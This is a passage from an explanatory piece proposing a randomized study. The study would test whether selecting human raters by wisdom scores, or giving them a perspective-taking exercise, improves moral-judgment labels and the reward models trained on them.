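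Random errors in measuring label quality would make the correlation look too small. The researchers could use the repeated cases to estimate this noise and correct for it. They should not correct for noise in the wisdom scores, because a company would have to hire people using those imperfect scores. If the correlation came out at 0.2 among 500 people, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.28. Hiring the top fifth would then raise label quality by 0.16 to 0.40 standard deviations.

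That estimate would come from only half of the applicants, because the researchers would randomly assign the other half to a reflection exercise instead of selection. Before each batch of cases, the exercise group would spend a few minutes imagining how everyone involved in a situation might see it. The other group would proofread for the same amount of time, so that a longer break couldn't explain any difference.

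The company could then compare the expected gain from hiring only the top fifth with that from hiring everyone and adding the exercise. With 500 people in each group, the study would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations from the exercise. If the exercise helped as much as the screen, it would be the better choice, because the company would not have to reject anyone or change the mix of values among its raters.

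Better labels might still not produce a better model. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models. It is also unknown whether doing so by wisdom would. The company could test this by asking the 100 highest scorers in the proofreading group and 100 random members of that group to label 300 new cases each, without overlap. That would give 30,000 labeled cases per group, nearly as many as the 33,000 requests behind InstructGPT's reward model. The company could then train one reward model on each set, use both to choose between answers to new moral questions, and ask the panel which choices are better without revealing which model made them.
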